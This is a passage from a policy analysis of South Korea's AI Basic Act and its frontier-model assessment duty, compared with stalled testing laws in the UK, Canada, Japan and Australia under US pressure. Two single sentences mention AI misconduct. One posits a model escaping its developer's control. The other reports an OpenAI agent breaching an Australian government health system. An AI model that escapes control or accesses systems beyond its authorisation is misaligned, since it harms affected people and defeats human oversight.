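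ITIF objects that compute does not reliably predict risk, and would drop it as the trigger. The other two conditions partly address this objection, since a large but harmless model would not meet the third, but they do not help with a dangerous model trained on less compute. ITIF would rely instead on the safety institute's tests of deployed models in high-impact sectors. Those tests could catch dangers that a compute threshold misses, but they would come too late for a model that people had already downloaded.

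Compute is also hard to count. The software industry group BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raised this problem in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), its comments on the draft notice. Under the draft, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) counts towards the total. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 1 × 10^25, the result reaches the threshold. If the change also counts as substantial, the second company takes on every Article 32 duty. BSA points out that this company may know little about the original training data or test results, while the original developer has none of these duties because its own model falls below the threshold.

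BSA is right that the duty would fall on the company with less information. But fine-tuning on that scale would take half the compute estimated for all of GPT-4's training, so few companies are likely to cross the threshold this way. BSA proposes making the second company responsible only for risks that its own changes create. That is fair to the company, but nobody would then have to assess the original model's risks.

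### What a developer risks by ignoring it

A developer that skips an Article 32 assessment can be fined only after the ministry investigates, orders it to stop or correct the breach, and finds that it ignored the order. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists the three breaches that lead to a fine: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea, and disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a breach.

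The maximum fine is 30 million won, a little over US$20,000. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that the annualised revenue of the American developer Anthropic had passed $65 billion. At that rate, the company would take in enough to pay the maximum fine in roughly ten seconds. A fine of 3 per cent of global revenue, the figure in Canada's failed bill, would be almost $2 billion for Anthropic.

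South Korea's duty is still binding, but the fine is too small to influence whether a large developer complies. A company might comply because it wants to avoid a public dispute with a government or because it needs Korean customers.

The requirement for a local representative may be more useful than the fine. Eichen notes that the act explicitly covers foreign companies whose AI may affect users in South Korea. A foreign company without an office there must appoint a representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily Korean users. The representative's tasks include submitting the Article 32 results. The ministry can therefore ask someone within reach of South Korean courts for an assessment, even if the developer trained the model in California.

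### Why the act passed in December 2024

The Assembly voted during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December. The act still passed with overwhelming support from both parties, according to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

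Shin & Kim count 19 AI bills that the Assembly merged into the act: five from the ruling party, twelve from opposition members and two that crossed party lines. Merging them gave many legislators a share of the credit and left neither side with a rival bill to defend. The acting president, standing in for Yoon, could also have sent the act back within 15 days of receiving it, but did not. This is strong evidence of cross-party support for an AI law in general, but a member who sponsored a bill to fund data centres, for example, had not necessarily thought about testing frontier models.

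The act's contents suggest why so many members could accept it. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists 46 articles, including three that parliament has added since the vote. Seventeen are in the chapter on developing AI technology and promoting the industry, on subjects such as training data, start-ups, data centres and help with selling abroad. Only six, Articles 31 to 36, deal mainly with companies' duties. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports lawmakers' claim that 80 to 90 per cent of the act promotes industry. That is roughly right if every article outside those six counts as promoting industry, but some of those other articles provide for investigations and fines.

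On the day of the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) summarized the act under three headings: new national bodies, including the safety institute; support for industry; and trust in high-impact and generative AI. The summary did not mention large models. Shin & Kim's note four days later also described the regulated technologies as high-impact and generative AI, although it listed Article 32 among the duties. Article 32 seems to have passed as a small part of a popular package. Members left the compute threshold to the decree, so they could not know how many models the article would cover.

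Bundling also gave companies a reason to accept regulation. *AI기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (전, 2025), a report for a free-market think tank, found that businesses welcomed greater legal certainty and expected more state support, but worried about how widely officials would apply the vague term "high-impact". Shin & Kim also expected the act to reduce regulatory uncertainty and help the domestic industry.

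South Korea also had its own developers to promote, which produced eight of the notable models of 2025. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the government's AI action plan from the national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), sets the goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers. ITIF puts the government's AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, up from 3.3 trillion the year before. These plans came after the vote, so they are better evidence of what the government wanted from the act than of why members voted for it.

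A home industry can also make regulation harder. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, reported by Lee, 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they did not feel ready to comply. A government that wanted national champions might have avoided regulating them. South Korea could both promote its AI companies and regulate them because most of the act offered companies help and its few duties carried small fines.

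The last explanation is timing. The Assembly voted 25 days before Donald Trump returned to the White House, and the act was promulgated on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration. South Korea's legislators therefore did not have to vote against the declared policy of a sitting US administration. But they had known the US election result for seven weeks, and many had introduced their bills before the election. There is no good evidence that they hurried to finish before the inauguration.

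The timing is more useful for explaining why the law survived. After January 2025, a government that disliked Article 32 would have had to repeal it, which is harder than letting a draft lapse. If the Assembly had still been merging bills that spring, it would have faced the same pressures as the other four countries. The broad package and the support of both parties have the most evidence as explanations for why an AI law passed, but they don't specifically explain why it included a duty to assess frontier models.

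### A year of preparation and a year without fines

The ministry had about a year to write the decree but started late. Lee reports that the ministry missed its own June 2025 deadline and published a first draft on 8 September. That draft already mentioned a possible grace period. In a revised version of 12 November, the ministry confirmed that it would not impose fines for at least a year after the act took effect.

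American industry groups wanted more relief. CCIA (2025), which represents large technology companies, raised concerns about the draft's rules on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments, and asked for a moratorium of six months to a year. In December, BSA (2025) urged the ministry to suspend all of the act's obligations on businesses. At least one Korean lawmaker proposed waiting until January 2029.

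The ministry kept the January start but made several concessions. It promised companies a support centre, according to The Asia Business Daily, and said it would use their feedback when writing later notices and guidelines. It also added exceptions to its power of investigation, the newspaper reported in a separate article. Officials can skip an investigation if they already have enough evidence, or if they think a complainant is pursuing private gain or trying to obstruct their work.

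Besides delaying fines, the ministry suspended investigations during the grace period except in very serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Because an Article 32 fine has to begin with an investigation, this in effect suspended the whole procedure. Lawyers disagree about corrective orders. Shin & Kim say the grace period covers them too, while Eichen says the ministry can still issue them. Officials have said they may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

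Critics outside industry thought the ministry had conceded too much. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, argued that the draft decree narrowed the act's scope to cover as few companies as possible. At the start, the government said that no domestic service counted as high-impact AI. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's vagueness would leave gaps and loopholes. Lee adds that the act focuses on paperwork, with little attention to whether the resulting systems are safe. She would replace the grace period with a phased timetable and larger fines.

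Industry raised Article 32 again in August 2026, when BSA asked the ministry to postpone the binding notice. BSA belongs to a working group that the ministry set up in March to review the act, and it expected the group to discuss whether compute was still the right measure. BSA argued that companies should not have to build procedures for rules that might soon change. During a postponement, developers would continue to work from guidelines they are free to ignore.

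BSA also wanted more time to report incidents and a narrower definition of an incident. It argued that companies might look for fewer risks if they had to report every risk that materialised. This is a reasonable concern about any system that relies on developers to examine themselves. BSA proposed limiting reports to concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That would reduce trivial reports, but it could also exclude near misses, such as a model that escaped its developer's control and was stopped before it hurt anyone.

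By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any developer had filed an Article 32 assessment. Developers must submit their results to the ministry, so a company could have filed without the public knowing. A developer that had not filed would have faced little risk of enforcement because investigations were suspended.

### American trade demands

The clearest American demands on South Korea's digital rules concerned laws other than the AI Basic Act. In a joint fact sheet issued in November 2025 as part of their trade negotiations, the two governments agreed that South Korea's digital laws and policies should not discriminate against US companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The fact sheet gave network usage fees and online platform regulation as examples. Its wording was broad enough for an American developer to invoke against AI rules too, but it did not single out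 the AI Basic Act.

The US Commerce Department's advice to exporters was much milder. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* calls the act flexible, explains the Article 32 conditions and tells American companies to check whether those conditions apply to them before entering the market. It also says South Korea "remains attractive". Because this is commercial guidance and not a negotiating position, it does not rule out private complaints.

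Lee attributes the grace period to Korean companies' requests for more time and to delays in carrying out the European Union's AI Act. American pressure may also have contributed, though the complaints at home would have been reason enough. The ministry raised the idea during the trade talks and confirmed it two months later, in the same week that the two governments published the fact sheet.

If there was regulatory chill in South Korea, it affected enforcement, since the government never withdrew Article 32. It is also ordinary practice to phase in a new and complicated law. An extension of the grace period beyond January 2027 would be harder to explain as ordinary practice, particularly if the ministry still had no binding notice.

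### Attempts to change the act

Parliament first amended the act on 30 December 2025, before it had taken effect. The amendment was mainly about promoting the AI industry, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Some of it applied from January 2026 and the rest from 21 July. The revised decree that the government approved in July dealt with public procurement, support for start-ups, and help for people who have difficulty using AI, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

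A second wave of proposals that summer included stricter rules. Members introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Some would ease the labelling rules or make it easier to use training data, while others would extend protection to workers and children. A bill from Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do and to manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems.

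The bill of 3 August, the most relevant to frontier models, would let the state designate and manage AI models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party proposed it with nine other members. Kim had also sponsored one of the 19 bills that became the original act, when his party was in government. By 2026 the party was in opposition, and he was still seeking to regulate AI.

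The sponsors said that powerful new models had made threats to national security and public safety real, while the existing act had only general provisions on high-impact AI. This understated Article 32, which already covers the most powerful models. Article 32 leaves it to developers to work out whether their models meet the three conditions and to assess those that do. The sponsors' August bill would let the state designate a model because of the danger it posed. That might cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but officials would need enough information about the model to recognise the danger.

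On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were before the Assembly's science committee and two were open for public comment.

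## The order of events: US pressure and the Paris summit

If American pressure made governments give up binding testing duties, it must have begun before they changed their plans. The obvious starting point is 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the White House, although cautious governments could have begun adjusting after his election on 5 November 2024. It also matters what US officials objected to, because a threat over a tax on online advertising is only indirect evidence of pressure over AI testing laws.

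### What US officials objected to

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the AI order that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Biden's order was the closest thing the United States had to a federal testing duty. It required developers of AI systems that posed serious risks, for example to national security or public health, to give the government their safety test results before release, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025). The revocation affected testing only under American law. Other governments had some warning, because Trump's team had signalled the repeal during the transition, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*.

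The revocation could have influenced foreign governments without any threat from Washington. In 2024, a middle power that demanded test results from American developers would have been asking for much the same information as the US government did, but a year later Washington had decided against requiring it. This weakened the case for legislating in Australia, which wanted its rules to fit with other countries'.

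Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and gave them 180 days to write an action plan. It did not mention other countries' laws.

Vice President JD Vance addressed other governments in a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He argued that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said he was troubled by reports that some governments might be "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that the United States would not accept this. His examples were the European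 Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its privacy law, the GDPR. He did not mention the EU's AI Act or any duty to test models.

In one passage that bears on frontier testing, Vance said that the companies demanding safety regulation were often those already ahead in the market, and that governments should ask who would benefit from such rules. Several leading developers had promised to test for dangerous capabilities, so a minister planning to turn those promises into law could expect Washington to disapprove. But Vance did not say what would happen to a country that went ahead.

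Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum that did threaten a penalty. The White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025) promises tariffs against governments that impose discriminatory or disproportionate burdens on American companies. It doesn't mention AI. Its main target is digital services taxes, which countries charge on the revenue of large online businesses, and it singles out those of the UK and Canada, among others. It also objects to network usage fees, limits on cross-border data flows, and rules that make streaming services pay for local productions, and it orders an investigation into whether British and EU rules lead American companies to moderate content or restrict speech.

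Some of the memorandum's general clauses could still cover a testing law. Officials had to consider any foreign regulation that might inhibit an American company's growth or "intended operation", which could include a duty to delay a release until tests are complete. They also had to consider any practice that might put the company's intellectual property at risk, which could include a duty to give evaluators a copy of the model. Even a neutrally worded law would fall mainly on American companies, because they develop most frontier models. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive memorandum to defend American companies and innovators from overseas extortion* (2025) lists AI development among the activities affected, which is a fair reading of the memorandum's scope but doesn't show that anyone in Washington had testing in mind.

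*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, explicitly supported testing. It called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US safety institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It also criticised international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Washington approved of testing but disliked making it compulsory.

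On 25 August, Trump used his social network to threaten tariffs again, along with export restrictions, over digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations (Butler, 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). He named no country, but people understood him to mean the EU's rules for companies such as Google, Apple and Meta, according to AP's *Trump Vows Retaliation Against Countries With Digital Rules Targeting U.S. Tech* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes* quotes him at greater length, including a broader warning to every country with digital "Legislation, Rules, or Regulations". Taken literally, that warning would cover an AI testing law, and a government that needed American chips and models might not have wanted to risk passing one.

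The United States then signed non-binding technology deals with the UK in September 2025 and Japan in October. Both deals supported AI policies that favour innovation and encouraged the British and Japanese AI institutes to work with their American counterpart on measuring what advanced models can do. Neither included a request for the UK or Japan to give up a testing law. The US suspended the British deal that December, and press reports attributed this to disputes over issues such as the digital services tax and food standards.

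Companies' complaints to US trade officials had a similar focus. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, cites a count of 260 complaints by ten American technology lobby groups against rules in more than 40 countries. The most common subject was restrictions on data flows, followed by digital services taxes and cloud regulations. Canada was among the most frequent targets. The think tank says the lobbyists wanted to present every regulatory standard as a trade barrier. That would put testing laws at risk too, but testing was not among the three most common subjects.

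These public measures made clear that the US government was generally hostile to foreign technology regulation, although none of them included a demand that a middle power drop a frontier testing duty. A government deciding whether to introduce a new law might not have needed a more specific warning.

### How the Paris summit changed the subject

The Paris summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, had a much wider agenda than the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which had concentrated on the risks of frontier models. Its central themes were innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and inclusion, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*.

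The declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, the future of work, sustainability and international cooperation. It announces a platform for AI projects in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. A short paragraph on trust and safety praises the two earlier summits, but only "notes" the voluntary commitments made there. The declaration does not mention frontier models, weapons or testing before release, and it does not record whether companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

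Vance's speech cannot have caused this change. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that the Council had already circulated the text to member states on 7 February, four days before he spoke. American officials might have influenced the drafting in private. If so, they did not get everything they wanted, because the US reportedly questioned the wording on "sustainable and inclusive AI" and the final text kept both ideas.

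France also had its own reasons for wanting a different kind of summit. The organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI sector, according to AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron called for less red tape while still arguing for trustworthy AI, DW reported. European governments' own worries about falling behind therefore contributed to the change of subject.

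Fifty-eight countries signed the declaration, including Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and China, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the UK did not sign. Three of the four governments that held back on testing laws were thus willing to sign a text that Washington had rejected. Signing had few drawbacks for them, because the declaration placed no obligations on American companies.

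### Why the UK did not sign

The British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. When journalists asked whether the refusal had anything to do with American objections, a Downing Street spokesman replied, "This isn't about the US", according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025). He said the government was acting in the national interest, which meant balancing opportunity and security.

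The minister Baroness Twycross gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. She added that the UK agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025). The government kept to its account, but her letter is hardly a second piece of evidence for it, since it used almost the same words as in February.

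BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, found it difficult to tell what in the declaration the UK government disagreed with. His criticism doesn't quite apply, because the government complained mostly about what the text left out, and the declaration does contain very little about national security. The Law Gazette concluded that the UK and US had refused to sign for apparently contrary reasons, since the UK found the statement too vague and the Trump administration disliked attempts at global regulation.

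The official explanation is therefore plausible, but it doesn't fit well with the government letting its own testing bill lapse soon afterwards. If the declaration was too weak on security, compulsory testing at home would have been an obvious way to do better.

Three days after Vance's speech, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Jackson (2025) reports in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that some observers saw the change as a move away from caution and towards the national interest.

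The new name fits the government's stated reason for not signing in Paris, since both put security first. It would also have pleased Washington, because Vance had just complained about ideological bias in AI and censorship in the name of safety. Even if the renaming was a concession to the Trump administration, the institute kept evaluating dangerous capabilities, which is the work a frontier testing law would have required.

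The next summit, the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, brought binding tests no closer. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives describes the summit's central ideas as "sovereign AI" and "democratic AI", which governments often invoked but struggled to define. Canada's AI minister went to discuss cooperation and technology partnerships, while Canada still had no AI law in force.

### Canada and Japan

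| Date | US action | Decision in one of the four countries |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Trump wins the election | Kyle promises a UK testing law within a year |
| **December 2024** | | Japan's expert group publishes a draft report favouring a light law |
| **6 January 2025** | | Canada's Parliament is prorogued and its AI bill lapses |
| **20 January 2025** | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | |
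| **11 February 2025** | Vance speaks in Paris | The UK declines to sign the declaration |
| **14 February 2025** | | The UK renames its institute |
| **21 February 2025** | Trump signs the tariff memorandum | |
| **Late February 2025** | | The press reports a delay to the UK bill; Japan's cabinet approves its bill |
| **July 2025** | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | |
| **August 2025** | Trump threatens tariffs over digital rules | |
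| **September–October 2025** | Technology deals with the UK and Japan | |
| **December 2025** | The US suspends the UK deal | Australia ends work on mandatory guardrails |

Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before Trump took office, so none of his measures as president can have caused this. He contributed indirectly to the fall of Justin Trudeau's government. After winning the US election, he threatened Canada with tariffs, and the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, resigned in December 2024, partly over how to respond. Trudeau announced his departure three weeks later. The American pressure on his weak government had no apparent connection to the AI bill.

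The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives presents the bill's failure as an example of industry using trade pressure against regulation, but the details it gives are domestic. It describes a consultation that industry dominated and in which civil society and workers had no part, followed by years of controversy. The think tank campaigns for stronger regulation and has reason to stress the industry's influence, yet it doesn't describe Washington as playing a direct part in the failure.

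The later decision not to revive the bill is different, because Mark Carney's government made it while Trump was threatening Canada's trade. The US openly pressured Canada over its digital services tax. The February memorandum named the tax, Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025, and Canada announced within days that it would drop the tax. The US issued no comparable public ultimatum over AI testing. Having just made one concession, Carney's government might have been reluctant to start another dispute, but this is a guess.

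Canadian officials may also have doubted that a rule would work. At an Ottawa meeting on AI safety in June 2026, an unnamed policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and therefore wanted middle powers to form a coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The remark doesn't fully apply to testing, because a country can enforce a testing duty in its own market more easily than it can stop development elsewhere. But a government that drops a rule because it expects foreign developers to ignore it has a somewhat different motive from one that fears retaliation.

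Japan's preference for soft law predates all of these events. A 2021 economy ministry report concluded that general, legally binding requirements for AI were unnecessary at that time. In April 2024, the government published voluntary guidelines for business. In December 2024, the expert group's draft report recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary action where possible.

Japan's cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025, a week after the tariff memorandum, but the group had settled on its light approach before Trump took office. The group finished its draft after the US election, so anticipation of US pressure could have played some part. But the choice can be explained without it, because the government had favoured the same approach for years. The ruling party's stricter outline was the departure from Japan's usual policy.

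The order of events can show that a preference came before Trump, but not why officials held it. Japanese officials may have preferred soft law partly because it avoided conflict with foreign suppliers, which would be the habitual caution that Tienhaara describes.

### The British delay and the unnamed sources

Of the four countries, the UK is where a change of plan most closely followed American actions. Later in February 2025, after Vance's speech, several outlets reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill until at least the summer. The reports specifically concerned a frontier testing duty, not technology regulation in general.

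City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* attributed the news to three Labour sources and said ministers were wary of discouraging investment, especially by American technology companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* went further, saying fears of an American backlash had repeatedly delayed the bill.

These articles probably have a common origin, so they don't independently confirm the claim. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's note, attributes the claim to a single newspaper report. Jackson relies on the same newspaper for the unnamed Labour sources, who are probably the same people as City AM's three sources.

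It is also unclear whether the sources had taken part in ministers' discussions or were backbenchers repeating gossip, which would make their account of little value. They may also have had their own motives. A supporter of the bill might blame Trump to embarrass ministers into publishing it, while someone defending the government might rather blame Washington than admit that the bill wasn't ready. But if worry about the US reaction did hold ministers back, an anonymous briefing is one of the few ways the public would hear about it.

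Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the House of Commons committee on technology policy, spoke on the record. She had believed the bill was coming soon. According to Jackson, she said the committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the bill's absence was a response to criticism of Europe's approach by Vance and Elon Musk. She was well placed to ask, and as a member of the governing party she had little to gain from embarrassing it. But the question is evidence only that the committee suspected this, and Onwurah did not claim to have seen a decision or document that confirmed it.

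The technology department replied that it still intended to legislate. It said it was refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment" and would hold a public consultation in due course. In the reply as Jackson quotes it, the department did not deny an American influence, whereas Downing Street had flatly denied one over the Paris declaration. The consultation never took place, though the department's officials may have meant what they said in March 2025.

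The bill was already late when Trump took office, so the timing is less clear-cut than the press reports suggest. Lewis Silkin and City AM both say the bill was originally expected by the end of 2024. On 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration, Keir Starmer launched an AI Opportunities Action Plan that concentrated on innovation and, as Jackson notes, made little mention of safety. Starmer's government was already giving AI growth more attention than AI safety, and American pressure may have strengthened that preference.

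The UK also kept several measures that Washington opposed much more openly than the testing bill. It kept its digital services tax, although the February memorandum had named it. New child-safety duties under the Online Safety Act, which regulates content on internet platforms, took effect in July 2025 despite American complaints about speech and moderation. If ministers had chosen which policies to drop by how much they annoyed the Trump administration, they would not have dropped the testing bill first.

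But those measures were already law. Repealing the tax would have cost the Treasury money, and weakening child protection would have caused a public row. The AI bill had no published text and few voters were waiting for it, so ministers could delay it without announcing a decision. Even mild pressure can stop a bill in that position, so Britain's resistance over the tax and online safety does not show that US pressure had no effect on its plans for testing.

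### Australia's defiance on other technology rules

Australia ended work on its mandatory guardrails in December 2025, after both of Trump's tariff threats, so the threats could have deterred it. But in the same month Australia began enforcing a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which directly affected some of America's largest technology companies. A government that was generally afraid to regulate those companies would have had good reason to postpone the ban.

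A Reuters report in TimesLIVE in September 2026 describes several other disputes. The Trump administration was angry about the age limit and about levies on platforms that carry Australian news. American officials also called an Australian plan to make companies responsible for users' safety "censorship". Australia had refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption to train models on copyrighted work without first negotiating licences.

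The copyright decision is the most useful comparison because it affected the same companies that a frontier testing duty would have. Both companies also had partnerships with planned data centres in Australia, so the decision went against potential investors. In the same report, Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, suggested that the government either did not expect a backlash from Washington or had decided that local concerns mattered more.

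Fraser was speaking after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had breached an Australian government health system, which made regulation more popular, so his explanation may not apply to December 2025. Domestic support could still explain the difference between the policies. Parents wanted the social media ban, and writers, musicians and publishers wanted copyright protection, but no group stood to benefit as obviously from mandatory guardrails. The government may have been willing to anger Washington for a popular policy but not for an obscure one.

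That would be a selective chill. It is harder to disprove than a general fear of the United States, because almost any act of defiance can be explained by saying that the government cared more about that issue. The claim would need some sign that Australian ministers wanted the guardrails and dropped them because of American objections, and the public sequence of events does not show one.

### How much the dates can settle

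Trump's presidential measures came too late to have caused the lapse of Canada's bill, nor could Vance's speech have caused the earlier change of agenda in Paris. US pressure from Trump could have played a part between his election and inauguration only if governments were anticipating what he would do, and anticipation leaves much less of a public record than a threat does.

It is much harder to show that one event caused a later one. The British delay followed Vance's speech by less than two weeks, but ministers were also pursuing growth, and American policy had changed what other countries could expect from an international testing regime. All three could have influenced the decision. Dated internal drafts would help to separate them. If officials had a finished bill in January 2025 and ministers withdrew it in February after discussing tariffs, the case that American pressure deterred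 them would be strong. If the bill was still unfinished and ministers were arguing about its scope, that case would look much weaker.

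## The argument from growth and investment

The four governments explained their caution mostly in economic terms. They wanted more investment in AI and wider use of it, and they worried that new rules would hinder both. A government could hold that view without prompting from Washington, so the economic argument is the main support for the idea that they held back on principle. This argument is also easier to check than a private fear, because it rests on claims about costs, markets and investors.

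### What ministers and their advisers said

The UK Government made this argument most fully in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote at Peter Kyle's request. Clifford called the country's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation a strength compared with more regulated places, and wanted ministers to preserve it. He described the UK as a medium-sized country with a tight budget that had to attract capital and talent from abroad. He judged the risks of investing too little in AI to be much greater than those of investing too much.

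Clifford, however, wrote that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, and that it was "essential to act quickly" to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models. He did not advise against a frontier law, and his main condition was that any rules preserve the trust and collaboration the AI Safety Institute had built with developers. Ministers who delayed the testing bill for the sake of growth therefore ignored part of the growth advice they had commissioned.

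Canada's tone changed when Evan Solomon became its first AI minister. In his first speech, on 10 June 2025, he said the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). Karadeglija (2025), reporting for The Canadian Press, lists his priorities as a bigger AI industry, wider adoption, public trust and national sovereignty over the technology. Solomon said getting AI regulation right was critical to Canada's "economic destiny" and that he would concentrate on data protection and privacy. Shankar (2025), in *Canada’s new AI minister says he won’t ‘over-index’ on AI regulation*, reports him saying that Canada's fight was not to prevent or constrain change, or to scare people.

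The emphasis was much the same a year later, when the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) presented AI as a way to raise productivity and competitiveness. Solomon was by then also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario, and holding both roles raised a conflict of interest similar to the one critics had seen in the earlier bill.

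Solomon's remarks are good evidence of his priorities but weaker evidence about testing, because "over-indexing" is a complaint about regulation in general and could apply to any part of the failed bill.

Japan's government used weak investment as an argument for passing its AI bill. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill began with the claim that Japan was behind in developing and using AI. It cited Stanford University figures that put private AI investment in 2023 at about $67.2 billion in the United States, $7.8 billion in China and $3.8 billion in the UK. Japan came twelfth, with $0.7 billion. The outline also cited a survey in which 9 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46 per cent in the United States and 56 per cent in China.

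The law that followed was meant to encourage developers and reassure the public. The AI Strategic Council's *Overviews of Interim Report*, a summary of the expert advice behind the law, sets the goal of making Japan the friendliest country in the world for developing and using AI. According to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, the final version of that advice, from February 2025, was markedly more cautious about regulation than the debate in Japan had been a year earlier. The experts also advised the government to keep reviewing the law as risks developed.

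Japanese ministers treated safety and growth as compatible. In *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies*, slides for a July 2025 briefing, the science and technology minister Minoru Kiuchi (2025) argued that Japan's AI industry would be more competitive if the country addressed both the benefits of AI and its risks, including more sophisticated cyberattacks. This reasoning can support a testing duty and voluntary guidelines equally well, so the case for leaving out penalties also depended on the belief that penalties would deter companies.

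### The Productivity Commission's advice

Australia has the most detailed record of its reasoning. In December 2024 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, to propose reforms that would raise productivity. He noted in the terms of reference that productivity growth in the decade to 2020 had been the slowest in 60 years. In its interim report of August 2025, the commission recommended AI-specific regulation only as a last resort and advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails, as Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025) explains.

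The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), is dated 10 December, just after the National AI Plan ended that work, so only the interim advice can have influenced the decision.

The commission wanted each regulator to carry out a "gap analysis" before anyone wrote a general AI law. The regulator would:

1. Establish how people use AI in its field, or soon will.
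2. Estimate how much risk of harm this adds to what would happen without AI.
3. Check whether existing law covers the added risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement.
4. If not, amend the law in a way that applies whatever technology people use.
5. Propose an AI-specific rule only if none of this is feasible or sufficient.

Sexual deepfakes were one of its examples. AI made such images easy to produce, and in 2024 parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The offence addresses the harm directly, so it would still apply to images made with a new kind of software.

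The commission argued that the guardrails ignored what existing laws could do, and that they would treat every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It also objected that they regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping, which do not in themselves prevent harm. Medical devices already had similar requirements, so applying the guardrails to them would have added cost without improving safety.

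All three objections are persuasive when applied to a hospital or a bank, but much less so when applied to a frontier developer. Existing law can punish someone who uses a model to attack a power company, but it does not require anyone to find out beforehand whether the model makes such attacks easier. A frontier testing duty would be meant to cover the models behind products like ChatGPT. Waiting for harm to occur before acting is a poor approach when the harm is rare, very large and hard to reverse.

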